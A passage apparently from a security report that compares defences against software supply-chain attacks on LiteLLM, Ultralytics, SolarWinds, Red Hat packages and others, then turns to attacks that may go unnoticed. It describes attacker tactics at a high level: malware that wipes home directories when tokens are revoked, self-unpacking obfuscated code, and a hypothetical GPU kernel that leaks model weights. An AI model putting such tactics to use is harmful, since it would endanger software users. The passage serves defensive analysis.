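| TanStack | Misses | Prevents | Misses | Exposes | Misses | Exposes | Limits harm |
| LiteLLM, October | Misses | Prevents | Unclear | Exposes | Misses | Unclear | Limits harm |

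These are judgements about what each check could have done, since most of the suppliers and users lacked at least one of them. For example, signatures and provenance would have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM only if LiteLLM had already been using them.

Waiting three days before installing new releases would have worked well against the attacks in the table, because other people found most of them within hours. It would have done little against the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months. PyPI recommends such delays but warns that they can hold back urgent security fixes, so users need a way to install those without waiting.

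In most of these cases, the malicious code was never in the supplier's repository, so reading the source would not have exposed it. Rebuilding the software from source and comparing the result with the release would have, although for SolarWinds only the company or an auditor with access to its private source could have done this. Reviewing the published package would also have been more useful than reading the source. For example, LiteLLM's October release contained a compressed block of code that unpacked and ran itself, which should make a reviewer suspicious.

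A provenance check might have stopped that release if the pipeline did build from a lookalike repository and recorded that repository's name. If the provenance listed LiteLLM's real repository, the release would have passed.

Revoking credentials limits the damage after an attack. Ultralytics would have prevented its last two malicious releases if it had revoked its unused token earlier. But attackers have started to plan for revocation. Commit reports that the malware in Red Hat's packages would erase the user's home directory if someone revoked the stolen tokens before removing the malware. Victims therefore have to remove the malware first, while the attacker's credentials still work.

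### Attacks that nobody noticed

Incident reports include only the attacks that someone found, and some were found partly by luck. The malware in LiteLLM's March release had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was meant to steal from. Trend Micro argues that without this mistake, the attackers might still be stealing secrets. The attackers also tried to hide the attack by using a compromised GitHub account to close the public report about it, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

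The number of victims can remain uncertain for months after an attack is discovered. According to G DATA, the names of companies affected by the March attack became public only in August. PyPI's figure of 119,000 downloads is not a count of victims, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times.

The known cases are probably the easier ones to detect. Most of the malware searched for passwords and sent them to an outside server, behaviour that security companies routinely look for. A GPU kernel that copied a few weights only when a matrix had an unusual width would leave far fewer traces, and few people have the tools to examine it. The lack of a public case involving accelerator code is therefore weak evidence that no such attack has happened.
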